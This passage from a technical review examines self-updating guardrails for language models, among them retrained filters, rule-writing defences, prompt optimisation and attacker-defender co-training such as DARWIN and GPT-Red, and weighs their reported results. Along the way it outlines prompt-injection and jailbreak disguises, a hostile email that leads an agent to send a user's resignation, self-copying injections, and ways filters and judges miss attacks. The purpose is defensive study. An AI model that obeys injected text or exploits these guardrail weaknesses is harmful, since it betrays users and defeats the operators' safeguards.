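d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is a list of numbers that the filter computes for the request, μ is the average of these lists for either safe or unsafe training requests, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If the list had only one number, the formula would give its distance from the average in standard deviations. For example, if safe requests average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, a request at 65 has a distance of 3. The system calculates the distance to both averages and treats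 the request as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. In the best-performing version, the threshold is set so that 1% of training requests exceed it.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary requests. The detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks. Of the requests it flagged, 96.8% were jailbreaks, so it wrongly flagged about 33 ordinary requests (3.5%). Its F1 score was 96.1. The developers had trained the detector to separate ordinary requests from a public collection of 17,176 jailbreak prompts, and they don't report checking whether that collection included any of the ten test types.

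Each flagged request then triggers an update through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate on a new attack type after a median of two updates, each using one prompt. Llama Guard needed four with the same method. Encoded requests and requests in Zulu took longer.

The experiment omits the judging step. All the prompts used for updates were jailbreaks, and the researchers supplied the correct label. In production, some unfamiliar requests would be legitimate, such as a customer's question in Zulu, and the system would need to distinguish these from attacks before learning from them. The tests also include no legitimate requests in the same unusual forms, so a filter that had learned to block everything in Zulu would get a perfect score.

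When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, its detector never flagged the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice, so it never retrained on either. The detector probably missed them because they are written in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard compares each request with the average safe request and the average unsafe one. Encoded text is far from both averages, but a calm paragraph of bad advice about a gas leak can be as close to the safe average as good advice would be.

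The comparison puts AdaptiveGuard at a disadvantage because staff and customers helped SESG find threats, while AdaptiveGuard had to find them alone. Its score of 18.80 on territory therefore measures its detector, not how well it would have learned from the right examples. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20–60% of the examples, but the Sangfor team gave AdaptiveGuard all the examples. It then scored between 86.35 and 94.49, below SESG each time but well above Sangfor's first filter.

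### Forgetting earlier threats

Training a model on something new can weaken what it learned before, because the same weights are used for both. A guardrail retrained to block requests written in rhyme might start missing the encoded requests it had already learned to block.

Yang and colleagues report little forgetting, but their tests can't establish this. They updated one filter on ten attack types in turn and found that it blocked 100% of each, but they tested each type just after the filter had learned it and did not retest the earlier ones. On ordinary requests, the updated filter had an F1 of 85, compared with 80 when they retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA. However, 640 of those 954 requests were unsafe, so a filter that blocked everything would also score about 80. Full retraining may have produced a filter close to that, and LoRA scored only five points higher.

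Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, measured forgetting directly. They trained a protected model, instead of a separate guardrail, on nine types of prompt injection in turn, and calculated backward transfer:

Backward transfer = average over earlier types of (share of attacks stopped at the end − share stopped just after learning that type)

Backward transfer measures how protection against earlier attack types changes after training on later ones, and a negative value means forgetting. With a method that learns from stored pairs of good and bad answers, it was −0.231, so protection against earlier types fell by 23 percentage points on average. With a method in which the model writes new answers and a judge scores them, it was +0.028. Both methods also trained on 60 earlier examples, so keeping old examples was not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. The second method gave slightly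 negative results on at least one of two other models, the lowest being −0.052.

Further training can do worse damage when it includes no security examples. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guardrails on 2,000 harmless, unrelated instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards. Its answers were then neither refusals nor harmful help, which suggests it had stopped giving usable verdicts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 deteriorated only partly. The researchers used only 20 harmful prompts and searched the answers for keywords, so the percentages are rough.

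SESG avoids most forgetting by retraining on the examples kept from every round. After a threat's own round, F1 on that threat never fell by more than 1.5 points. The release gate would have allowed a larger decline because it compares each version only with the previous one, so a filter could lose 4 points on the same threat in every round and still pass.

Results on the published classical Chinese attack were less stable. Detection was 89% after the filter learned about this disguise, then varied between 85% and 95% over the next five versions. Meanwhile, F1 on Sangfor's own test for the same disguise stayed between 95 and 97. Sangfor could add outside tests like this one to its release gate, which would make it harder for an update to weaken protection unnoticed.

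With this approach, the training set keeps growing, because each round adds about 2,000 to 2,800 examples and SESG has to train on the old ones again. At 14 threats every two months, a year's additions would roughly equal the 200,000 examples used to train Sangfor's first filter. Retraining a small model on this much data is practical, but each update takes more computing as threats accumulate.

Piet and colleagues faced the same growth and tried to limit it by retraining only on the half of the data their detector was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector they never retrained. Their detector labels its own training data, so the uncertain half probably contains most of the wrong labels. SESG also did worse with hard examples alone, although a judge had checked its labels. An owner who wants to retrain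 on less data should therefore keep a sample of the easy examples too.

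## How does a defence write its own new rules?

Retraining a guardrail takes thousands of examples, and the training set grows with each new threat. A defence can instead leave its models unchanged and write a new rule after each failure. Slater's Self-Improving Safety Framework (SISF), published in November 2025 and since revised, writes a rule from a single failed request in about two seconds.

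### How SISF turns a failure into a rule

SISF puts an input filter in front of the protected model and a judge behind it. The filter checks each request against its rules. If no rule blocks the request, the protected model answers it, and the judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o) reads the request and the answer before the user sees anything. When the judge finds a harmful answer, SISF withholds it and sends the request, the answer and the judge's reasons to another model, GPT-4 Turbo, which writes a new rule for the filter. The filter starts with no rules, so at first only the judge can catch harmful answers.

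GPT-4 Turbo can write either a similarity test or a text pattern, which matches certain words that appear close together. One of Slater's published patterns, based on the request "How to pick a lock", blocks any request in which "how to", "instructions" or "guide" is followed within about 20 characters by "pick a lock". It would miss "How do I pick a lock?", which contains none of the three opening phrases. It would also block a hardware shop's customer who asks how to pick a lock for a garden shed.

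A similarity test compares meanings. SISF stores the embedding of the failed request and blocks any later request whose cosine similarity to it reaches a threshold, θ:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|) ≥ θ

Suppose the bank's chatbot has named shares in reply to a rhymed request, and the embedding of that request has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8). A reworded version has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have a length of 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.90, SISF blocks the reworded request. A rhymed question about opening hours with the embedding (1, 0) has a similarity of only 0.6 to the original request, so SISF lets it through. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

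If GPT-4 Turbo returns a rule in the wrong format, SISF uses a similarity test with a strict threshold of 0.95 instead, so every failure the judge catches produces a rule. SISF does not test new rules on legitimate requests, so the hardware shop would discover its problem only when a customer complained or an operator read the rules.

### SISF's results

Slater ran SISF five times on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and began each run with no rules. The protected model, Mistral-7B, had no safety training. Across the five runs, 0.27% of attacks succeeded, or about seven of 2,600 attempts. SISF wrote about 240 rules per run, which wrongly blocked 4.38% of 260 legitimate requests. That rate varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.39 percentage points.

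SISF writes one rule for each failure the judge catches. Of the 520 attack prompts in each run, the rules stopped 278 on average, and the judge caught nearly all of the other 242. Slater writes that 240 rules were enough to cover the 520 prompts, but 240 is roughly the number of prompts that the existing rules missed. Each rule stopped an average of 1.2 later prompts.

The 4.38% false positive rate appears to cover only the learned rules. In a separate test, the judge wrongly flagged 8 of 200 legitimate requests (4%). Legitimate requests have to pass both, so SISF could wrongly block about 8% of them if the rules and the judge make mistakes on different requests.

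Slater also does not make clear who or what decided whether an attack had succeeded. He calls the judge the "measurement instrument" for his later experiments and describes no separate scorer. If the judge scored its own work, any harmful answer it missed would count as a failed attack, and the true success rate would be higher than 0.27%. Some attacks did count as successes, so Slater may have counted every prompt that got past both the rules and the judge as a success. He does not say that he used this stricter measure.

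### What the learned rules added

Slater's test with frozen rules shows how many prompts SISF's learned rules block and how many only the judge catches. SISF wrote 159 rules while processing half of AdvBench, and Slater then stopped the learning and tested it on the other half. The rules blocked 178 of these 260 prompts, the judge caught 81, and one got through. The rules also blocked 6 of 260 legitimate requests (2.31%).

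A simple handwritten pattern filter blocked about 15% of AdvBench prompts and 1.73% of legitimate requests. The learned rules caught far more attacks at a similar false positive rate, but only 45 of the 159 rules matched any of the new prompts.

The new prompts came from the same collection as the old ones, AdvBench, which consists mainly of direct, undisguised requests. Slater did not test encoded requests, attacks spread over several messages or indirect prompt injection. The rules also did worse on a harder part of AdvBench. When he gave a fresh copy of SISF the 41 prompts that Llama Guard 4 had missed, its rules stopped five and the judge caught the other 36. SISF had little time to learn in that test, so the low figure may be partly due to a shortage of rules.

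Checking a request against the rules takes 11–15 milliseconds, while the judge needs about a second. But the rules save time only on requests they block, and the judge still has to check the answer to every legitimate request that gets through. In the earlier example of a service that receives 1,000 attacks among 1,000,000 requests, the rules would block 685 attacks and about 23,000 legitimate requests at the rates in the frozen test. A bank's legitimate requests may be less sensitive than Slater's, so the rules might block fewer of them, but the false positive rate would have to be below 0.07% for the rules to block more attacks than legitimate requests. Learned rules make more sense for an owner who cannot afford to judge every answer.

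False positives may also increase as rules accumulate. Slater repeated the experiment with three models that already refused some attacks, so SISF had fewer failures to learn from. It wrote 46, 62 and 223 rules for them, which wrongly blocked 0.38%, 1.92% and 2.31% of legitimate requests respectively. SISF has no automatic way to remove old rules, so a service that ran it for a year could end up with thousands.

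Slater also concludes that SISF needs both text patterns and similarity tests. He ran it once with each kind alone:

| Rules allowed | Prompts blocked by rules | Attacks that got through | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 279 of 520 | 1 | 5.00% |
| Similarity tests only | 36 of 520 | 2 | 0.00% |
| Both (average of five runs) | 278 of 520 | 1.4 | 4.38% |

His conclusion rests on single runs in which one or two attacks got through. With both kinds of rule, the number varied from zero to two between runs, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The number of blocked prompts is more informative. Text patterns did nearly all the blocking and probably caused nearly all the false positives. Similarity tests blocked few attacks and none of the 260 legitimate requests.

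### How CAITLYN tests a rule before using it

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the check on legitimate inputs that SISF lacks. It defends AI agents that read files, search results and web pages, where an attacker can hide a prompt injection. It starts with 24 defences, including instructions for a language model and scripts that look for known patterns. The scripts run first. If none of them finds an attack, CAITLYN makes two calls to the language model and blocks the text if either reports an attack.

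When an attack gets through, CAITLYN treats it as a counterexample, a case that shows its rules are incomplete. This idea comes from program synthesis, in which software writes a program, tests it, and uses each failed test to improve it. A language model proposes up to three rules per round for at most five rounds. The model receives a profile of the missed attack, such as its length and keywords, and a few similar known attacks, but not the text of the missed attack. This makes it harder for the model to write a rule that matches only that text.

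A proposed rule must match every missed attack in the group and may flag at most one of five legitimate texts. Five texts are too few to reveal most bad rules. A rule that wrongly flagged 20% of all legitimate texts would still have a 74% chance of passing this test. A second model then reviews the rules, and a filter removes those that are too broad. If CAITLYN has noticed suspicious behaviour but has no attack text to test a rule against, the rule first runs without blocking anything. It starts blocking only after at least one confirmed detection and no false positives.

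Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN with five agents on three existing benchmarks. The table gives the range across the agents and compares CAITLYN with a single language model acting as judge.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, single judge | Attack success, CAITLYN | False positives, single judge | False positives, CAITLYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6.8–16.8% | 0–0.4% | 0–0.4% | 0% | 0% |
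| ASPI | 5.4–19.4% | 1.1–2.2% | 1.1–2.2% | 3.2–9.7% | 12.9–19.4% |
| SafeClawBench | 20.0–33.3% | 17.9–24.2% | 2.1–5.8% | Not measured | Not measured |

CAITLYN did no better than the single judge on AgentDojo and ASPI, and it blocked more legitimate requests on ASPI. Judging by the percentages, ASPI's legitimate set appears to have contained only 31 requests, so CAITLYN probably blocked four to six of them. It did much better on SafeClawBench, but that benchmark has no legitimate requests, so part of the gain could come from blocking too much.

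These results appear to measure CAITLYN's original defences rather than its learning. They also show the limits of text patterns. In a separate detection test, the original scripts alone caught 3.2% of AgentDojo's attacks and 17.5% of SafeClawBench's. Adding the language model raised these figures to 100% and 82.1%.

### How much CAITLYN learned

To test the learning, Liang and colleagues built Emerging, a set of 200 injections in nine families. Many contain plausible but false details instead of obvious commands. In one, a file names a real security contact, but a later field gives an address that the attacker controls. CAITLYN ran on 100 of the cases, learned from the attacks it missed and kept four new rules.

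The attack success rate fell from 77.0% to 38.5% on the agent OpenClaw, from 79.5% to 39.5% on Codex, and from 77.5% to 39.5% on Hermes. Six static defences all left it above 72%. But the new rules did not make every attack half as likely to succeed. They stopped some families completely and had almost no effect on others, as the counts for OpenClaw show:

| Families | Cases | Successful before learning | Successful after learning |
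|---|---|---|---|
| Three families that the new rules stopped | 75 | 73 | 0 |
| Four families that they mostly missed | 85 | 81 | 77 |
| Two families that failed even without a defence | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 154 | 77 |

CAITLYN could learn from 100 of the 200 scored cases, but this does not fully explain the improvement. Of the 75 cases in the three stopped families, 38 were not available for learning, and the rules stopped those too. Those 38 probably resembled the other 37 closely, because Liang and colleagues generated all 200 cases from ten templates. The rules are also narrow, since each looks for a single line within a certain range of lengths, with fairly random characters and a particular kind of command. An attacker who could read the rules rewrote about a third of the blocked attacks to get past them.

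CAITLYN started 77 searches for new rules, and 59 produced nothing. The other 18 produced 24 rules that passed the five-text check, but the filter for broad rules removed 20 of them as unfit for use, so this later filter was essential. The model that proposed rules used about 2.18 million tokens (words or parts of words) in total, or more than 500,000 for each of the four rules that survived.

In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues presented the nine families one after another and measured detection on the 100 cases not used for learning. The original scripts and prompts caught 16%, and learning raised this to 30%, with the false positive rate unchanged at 1.6%. The wave-by-wave results show that all 14 additional detections came from two families. Ten were fake email follow-ups, which had never succeeded against any of the three agents in the other test, even without a defence. Only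 the remaining four were of a kind that had worked in that test.

When CAITLYN received the missed attacks from all nine families at once, it produced no usable rule. A proposed rule has to match every attack in its group, and no simple pattern fits all nine. An owner should therefore sort failures by type before asking for a rule, as Sangfor does before it retrains its filter.

CAITLYN can also share attacks and rules between installations. Sharing is off by default and requires human review, since a false contribution could poison every user's rules. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes HARD, a related defence for agents, which revises its protections after observed failures and reportedly outperforms handwritten ones.

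### Changing the instructions instead

A defence can also learn by changing the instructions that its models read. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four roles. One checks the request, one answers it if it seems safe, one checks the answer, and one refuses if either check finds a problem. Software tries different instructions and examples for the checking roles and keeps those that score best on labelled requests. For jailbreaks, these were 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The system therefore learns when someone supplies labelled examples and runs the optimisation, not from each attack it receives in use.

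The whole AegisLLM system improved the protected model's score on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark where lower is better, from 0.078 to 0.038. It refused 7.9% of the harmless requests, compared with 7.1% for the unprotected model. Two defences that retrain the protected model scored better, at about 0.02, but refused around half of the harmless requests. These results don't show how much the learning contributed, because the four-role system might do well with its original instructions.

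Another test isolates the effect of optimising the instructions, because it used the same models before and after. Cai and colleagues asked the system to recognise questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security. With Llama 3, it recognised 74.0% of the dangerous questions before optimisation and 97.9% after, while the share of general exam questions it wrongly flagged rose from 5.4% to 8.3%. With GPT-4o, recognition rose from 68.1% to 89.6% and false positives from 3.7% to 4.9%. Better instructions clearly helped the system recognise subjects that its owner had already chosen to restrict.

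The evidence on new attacks is weaker. Cai and colleagues took the 15 StrongREJECT attacks that worked best against the unprotected model and gave the system five examples of each of five attacks. It then refused 60.7% of harmful requests across all 15. With examples of ten attacks it refused 67.0%, and with all 15 it refused 73.0%. False refusals rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. The system seems to have learned something that applied to unseen attacks, but Cai and colleagues give no result for the system without any examples, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

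### Storing examples instead

GuardrailAgent, the example-storing system that Chang and colleagues built, has an input filter that first finds the three stored prompts most similar to a request. If they are not similar enough, a language model compares the request with summaries of attack methods from research papers. An output filter compares the protected model's answers with about 900 stored harmful answers.

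The rise in input detection from 3.3% to 80.0% came only from storing prompts that the input filter missed and the output filter caught. Chang and colleagues averaged three runs on a combined set of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, but they describe no separate test set, so later prompts could include close copies of stored ones. They also give no false positive rate for this experiment. Their published rate of 1.6% is for a system that started with about 2,400 stored prompts.

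This kind of learning also depends on the output filter detecting the failure. Chang and colleagues tested the fully stocked system on jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from the protected model. The input filter missed 13.7% of them, and the output filter caught only 15.9% of those. The system would therefore never learn from about five in six of the attacks its input filter missed. SISF has the same weakness in principle, although its judge caught every harmful answer in Slater's validation test.

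Stored examples can also be wrong. GuardrailAgent collects prompts from popular public datasets without checking each one by hand. It matched a harmless test request for a one-day tour of Rome to a stored "jailbreak" that was itself a harmless request for a travel plan. Deleting that entry would fix the mistake, but someone would have to find it first.

### How rules compare with retraining

| | Learned rules | Retrained guardrail |
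|---|---|---|
| Speed | SISF writes a rule in about two seconds | Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming a threat before the system generates examples and trains a new filter |
| Readability | A person can read a text pattern, but the numbers in a similarity test mean little without the original request | People can inspect the training examples and test results, but not the reasons for a decision in the weights |
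| Reach | Usually limited to similar wording or structure | Can extend to new wording and related disguises |
| Reversibility | Delete the rule | Restore an older version or retrain without the new examples |

Slater's and CAITLYN's experiments do not include a guardrail retrained on the same failures, so it is hard to measure whether new rules stop as wide a range of attacks as retraining does. The available results favour retraining. Sangfor's filter passed its tests on all six published threats, while CAITLYN's rules stopped only three of seven attack families. But Sangfor's filter was trained with help from staff and on thousands of examples, while CAITLYN's rules were written from a few missed attacks.

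Rules are easier to undo than retraining. If the hardware shop deletes the pattern about locks, its customers can ask about locks again and every other rule still works. If a retrained filter makes the same mistake, restoring the previous version also removes everything else it learned in that round. The owner could avoid that by retraining without the faulty examples, but would then have to repeat the tests.

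Readable rules help only if someone reads them. An operator could review 240 text patterns in an afternoon, but not thousands of rules that arrive every two seconds during an attack. CAITLYN limits this problem by allowing at most ten searches a day, keeping no more than 256 active rules and retiring unused ones. An owner could also use a rule as a temporary repair, save the failures it blocks as training examples, and delete it once a retrained filter stops the same attacks without it.

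## Can a defence improve by attacking itself?

SISF and CAITLYN write rules after an attack has got through. An owner can also train a second model to attack the defence. The owner rewards this attacker for each success, trains the defence on the successful attacks, then has the attacker try the improved defence. Researchers call this self-play or co-training. SESG generates examples that imitate a threat staff have already described, whereas a trained attacker can come up with threats that nobody has described.

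### The game as a min-max problem

For a guardrail, one formula covers the aims of both sides:

min over θ, max over φ: E[ℓ(G(A(x; φ); θ), y)]

Here x is a request and y is its correct label, harmful or legitimate. A is the attacker, which rewrites the request, and φ is everything about the attacker that can change, such as its weights or list of tricks. G is the guardrail's verdict on the rewritten request, and θ is the guardrail's weights. The loss, ℓ, is a penalty that grows as the verdict moves away from the correct label, and E is the average over all requests. The attacker chooses φ to maximise the average penalty, and the defence chooses θ to minimise that worst case.

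Suppose the attacker on the bank's chatbot knows two disguises, rhyme and program code, and the bank can choose between three filters. The figures are invented:

| Filter | Success of rhymed attacks | Success of coded attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rhyme | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on code | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Trained on both | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The third filter solves the min-max problem, although it is not the best against either disguise.

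With a real language model, there are too many possible rewrites to find the worst case exactly, so developers alternate between improving the attacker against the current defence and improving the defence against the current attacker. This process is not guaranteed to reach the min-max solution. Developers must also check that y is still correct after the rewriting. If the attacker turns a request for share tips into a question about opening hours, the filter should let the question through, and training the filter to block it would do harm.

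### How DARWIN's two sides train each other

The attacker in *DARWIN* keeps a list of strategies, each a reusable way of disguising a request. The list grew from 50 to 200. Candidate strategies come from public documents and forums, from combining or altering existing strategies, and from automatic analysis of failed attempts. A candidate joins the list only if it differs enough from the existing strategies and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small test model.

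When one disguise fails, the attacker adds another on top of it. It learns which combinations work with this rule:

T(i, j) ← T(i, j) + α[r + γ maxₖ T(j, k) − T(i, j)]

T(i, j) is the preference for trying strategy j after strategy i, and r is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The update rate α is 0.1. The term maxₖ T(j, k) is the strongest preference for any strategy k after j, and γ, set to 0.5, weights that term. With 200 strategies, every preference starts at 0.005. After one success, and after rescaling the preferences to add up to 1, the attacker chooses the successful follow-up about 9.5% of the time instead of 0.5%. This makes the attacker efficient but also encourages repetition.

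The guardrail started as the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard and trained for 20 rounds. Each round used 25 harmful and 225 legitimate requests, each in its original form and in disguise, for a total of 500 examples. The attacker had up to 20 attempts per request to get a harmful request allowed or a legitimate one blocked. Another language model then discarded any disguised version that had changed the task or its correct label. Over all 20 rounds, the guardrail trained on only 500 disguised harmful requests and 4,500 disguised legitimate ones.

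### What the rounds added

The 95.0% average recall compares with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard before this training and 89.0% for the best of the other static guardrails. The gain over Qwen3Guard is uneven across the nine benchmarks. Recall on S-Eval rose from 52.0% to 90.0%, which accounts for about two-fifths of the average improvement. On three other benchmarks, Qwen3Guard already caught at least 98% of unsafe requests.

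Some of the gain would have come from training on any set of attacks. To measure the contribution of the loop, the researchers trained other versions on the same number of examples:

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 84.7% |
| One fixed set of attacks, made by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed list of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
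| New attacks each round, from a fixed list of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| A growing list, without feedback from the guardrail | 91.7% |
| The full loop | 95.0% |

Training once on a fixed set gave about half the improvement, and the full loop gave the rest. A growing list was no better than a fixed list of 200 until the attacker also learned from the guardrail's verdicts. The training settings list a single random seed, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

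The guardrail's false positive rate was close to zero on six benchmarks, but these consist of exam and common-sense questions that a filter is unlikely to block. It wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest and 20.0% of those in JBB-Benign. Among the other guardrails, the one with the highest recall blocked 6.0% and 41.0%, respectively.

Disguising the legitimate requests was essential to keeping false positives low. Without this step, the false positive rate rose from 20.0% to 41.0% on JBB-Benign and from 1.2% to 18.5% on a set of questions about everyday objects. With no legitimate requests in training, the rates were 75.0% and 41.8%. Recall also rose in both cases, so a developer who looked only at recall would have picked a worse filter.

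The researchers also kept some families of attack out of the training. An early version of the guardrail let through 54% of these attacks, and the last version let through 26%. With a list fixed at 50 strategies, 49% still got through. The guardrail had therefore learned something that applied to new kinds of attack, but about a quarter still got through, even though nobody had adapted them to the guardrail.

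### Attackers that developers train for their own products

Google and OpenAI attack their own models in a similar way, but they train the protected model itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0 to make it send out a user's private data. Three search methods each found a few injections that worked, and a fourth used them to write thousands more. Software then ran the model on each injection again, with an added warning, to produce a correct answer, and a classifier kept only the answers that did what the user had asked. Google used these examples to train Gemini 2.5, which amounts to one round of the game per model version.

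OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster cycle for Atlas, a browser with an agent that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. An attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacking model uses the agent's reasoning and actions to improve the next attempt. An outside attacker would not see that reasoning. In one simulated case, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but did not publish how often attacks succeeded before or after the update.

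The largest of these attackers is GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing as some of its largest training runs of this type. As Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red*, each iteration gives the defending model a task and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data, and a place to insert text, such as one search result. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not control. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by abandoning the task. Both models then train on the result.

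After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so the failure rate could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. OpenAI also reports no increase in over-refusal but gives no figure.

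GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Access to the target probably explains part of this lead. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could query the defender first.

The search continues to find new problems. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents wrote the injected instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI plans to train future models against such injections.

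People still have a part in all these systems:

| System | Automatic steps | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| DARWIN | Find strategies, attack, check labels, retrain | Choose the source requests and the thresholds |
| Gemini 2.5 | Search for attacks, write and filter correct answers | Design the scenarios and train the next version |
| Atlas | Search for attacks in a simulator | Strengthen other safeguards and release the new agent |
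| GPT-Red | Attack, check validity, reward and update both sides | Build the scenarios, review the checks and run separate human red teaming |

Neither company describes a product that retrains and releases itself.

### Why more attacks can produce a weaker defence

An attacker model that is rewarded for every success can keep repeating the first method that works instead of finding others, a problem called mode collapse. One of GPT-Red's developers told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that the model is "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack". This persistence helps it find the most effective version of an attack, but it could fill a training set with near copies of the same attack.

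He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether this matters. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model and then trained a copy of the model on the attacks each tool had found. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the counts:

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which the attack worked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
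| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training (strongest unseen attack) | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. A difference of eight tasks in 40 could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded, so the percentages overstate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

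He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text, so an attacker can score well while repeating the same trick. RL-Hammer's developers had seen their attacker do this by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. In the bank's case, a thousand rhymed requests with different rhymes would look varied but train the filter against only one disguise.

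PIPETTE instead rewards variety of method. It breaks successful attacks into reusable components and gives the attacker an extra reward when an attack cannot be explained by components already found. It also changes how the agent is trained, judging individual steps in its reasoning as well as the final outcome. After training, standard injections worked in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, but attackers who revised their injections about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The agent completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training, so it had not become safer by refusing to work. These results reflect both changes, so they do not show how much the greater variety contributed.

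### Whether the two sides go round in circles

The bank's first two filters show how the game can cycle. The bank trains its filter on rhyme, so the attacker switches to code. The bank then trains the filter on code and it stops catching rhyme, so the attacker switches back. Each round looks like progress because the success rate of attacks using the current disguise falls from 60% to 5%, but the worst case never improves.

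Sood and colleagues' experiment, in which protection against earlier attacks fell by 23 percentage points, shows that a defence can forget in the way that a cycle requires. An attacker whose skill is stored in its weights could forget too. But none of the co-training experiments here documents a full cycle, and *DARWIN* provides some evidence against one. The researchers saved the attacker and the guardrail at seven stages and tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail. Later versions of each side did better against the other side's earlier versions. One attacker from midway through training succeeded on 84% of requests against the first saved guardrail. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each successive model.

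Continuing to use old opponents makes cycling less likely. DARWIN's list keeps strategies that worked earlier, and each round of training starts from the previous guardrail. Google runs its automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. GPT-Red trains against several defenders at once, so an attack that exploits one model's quirks gets less reward than one that works on many.

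### Learning the sparring partner's style

A defence can also improve steadily against its own attacker but remain weak against others. For example, injections that Shi and colleagues at Google had developed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When they ran their search methods again, directly against Gemini 2.5, one method succeeded 94.6% of the time in a test with calendar invitations. They acknowledge that testing only the older injections would have led them to overestimate the newer model's resistance.

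The full comparison covers three search methods in two settings, email and calendar:

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random fragments of text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Rewrites with advice from a second model | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Explores a branching set of rewrites | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, and about 60% of that drop came from the first method, whose attacks contain meaningless text and are probably the easiest to recognise. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and for the branching search the improvement was 46 percentage points on email but only 5 on calendar. The second method showed no such advantage for email.

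Other co-trained defences have the same weakness. DARWIN's attacker was tested against four released models that other teams had trained alongside their own attackers. With up to 60 attempts per request, it succeeded on 92–100% of requests. The models had learned to resist particular opponents, and DARWIN's attacker used different methods. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate is therefore limited evidence that it can resist other attackers, because OpenAI measured it with attacks from the same model that had supplied the training attacks.

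Ideas from outside the loop can reduce this problem. When DARWIN's attacker could not collect published strategies, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 52.0%, so a good part of its strength came from methods other people had invented. The experiment did not measure how much the guardrail improved. OpenAI feeds attacks seen in real use into the Atlas loop and still uses human and third-party red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

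Google also tested a protection that does not depend on the attacks used in training. It inserted a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. On Gemini 2.5, the warning reduced the branching search's success rate in the calendar tests from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had already reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this test a short instruction reduced the attack's success far more than the training did. But such a warning could also stop the agent from sharing private information with someone the user trusts, even when the user wants it to.

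## Can an automatic judge be trusted to steer the learning?

Most of the learning loops described so far rely on a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Judges do well when an attack leaves a concrete trace, such as an email sent to the attacker. They do much worse with disguised harmful answers, which are often the cases a defence most needs to learn from.

### Why mistakes matter more in a loop

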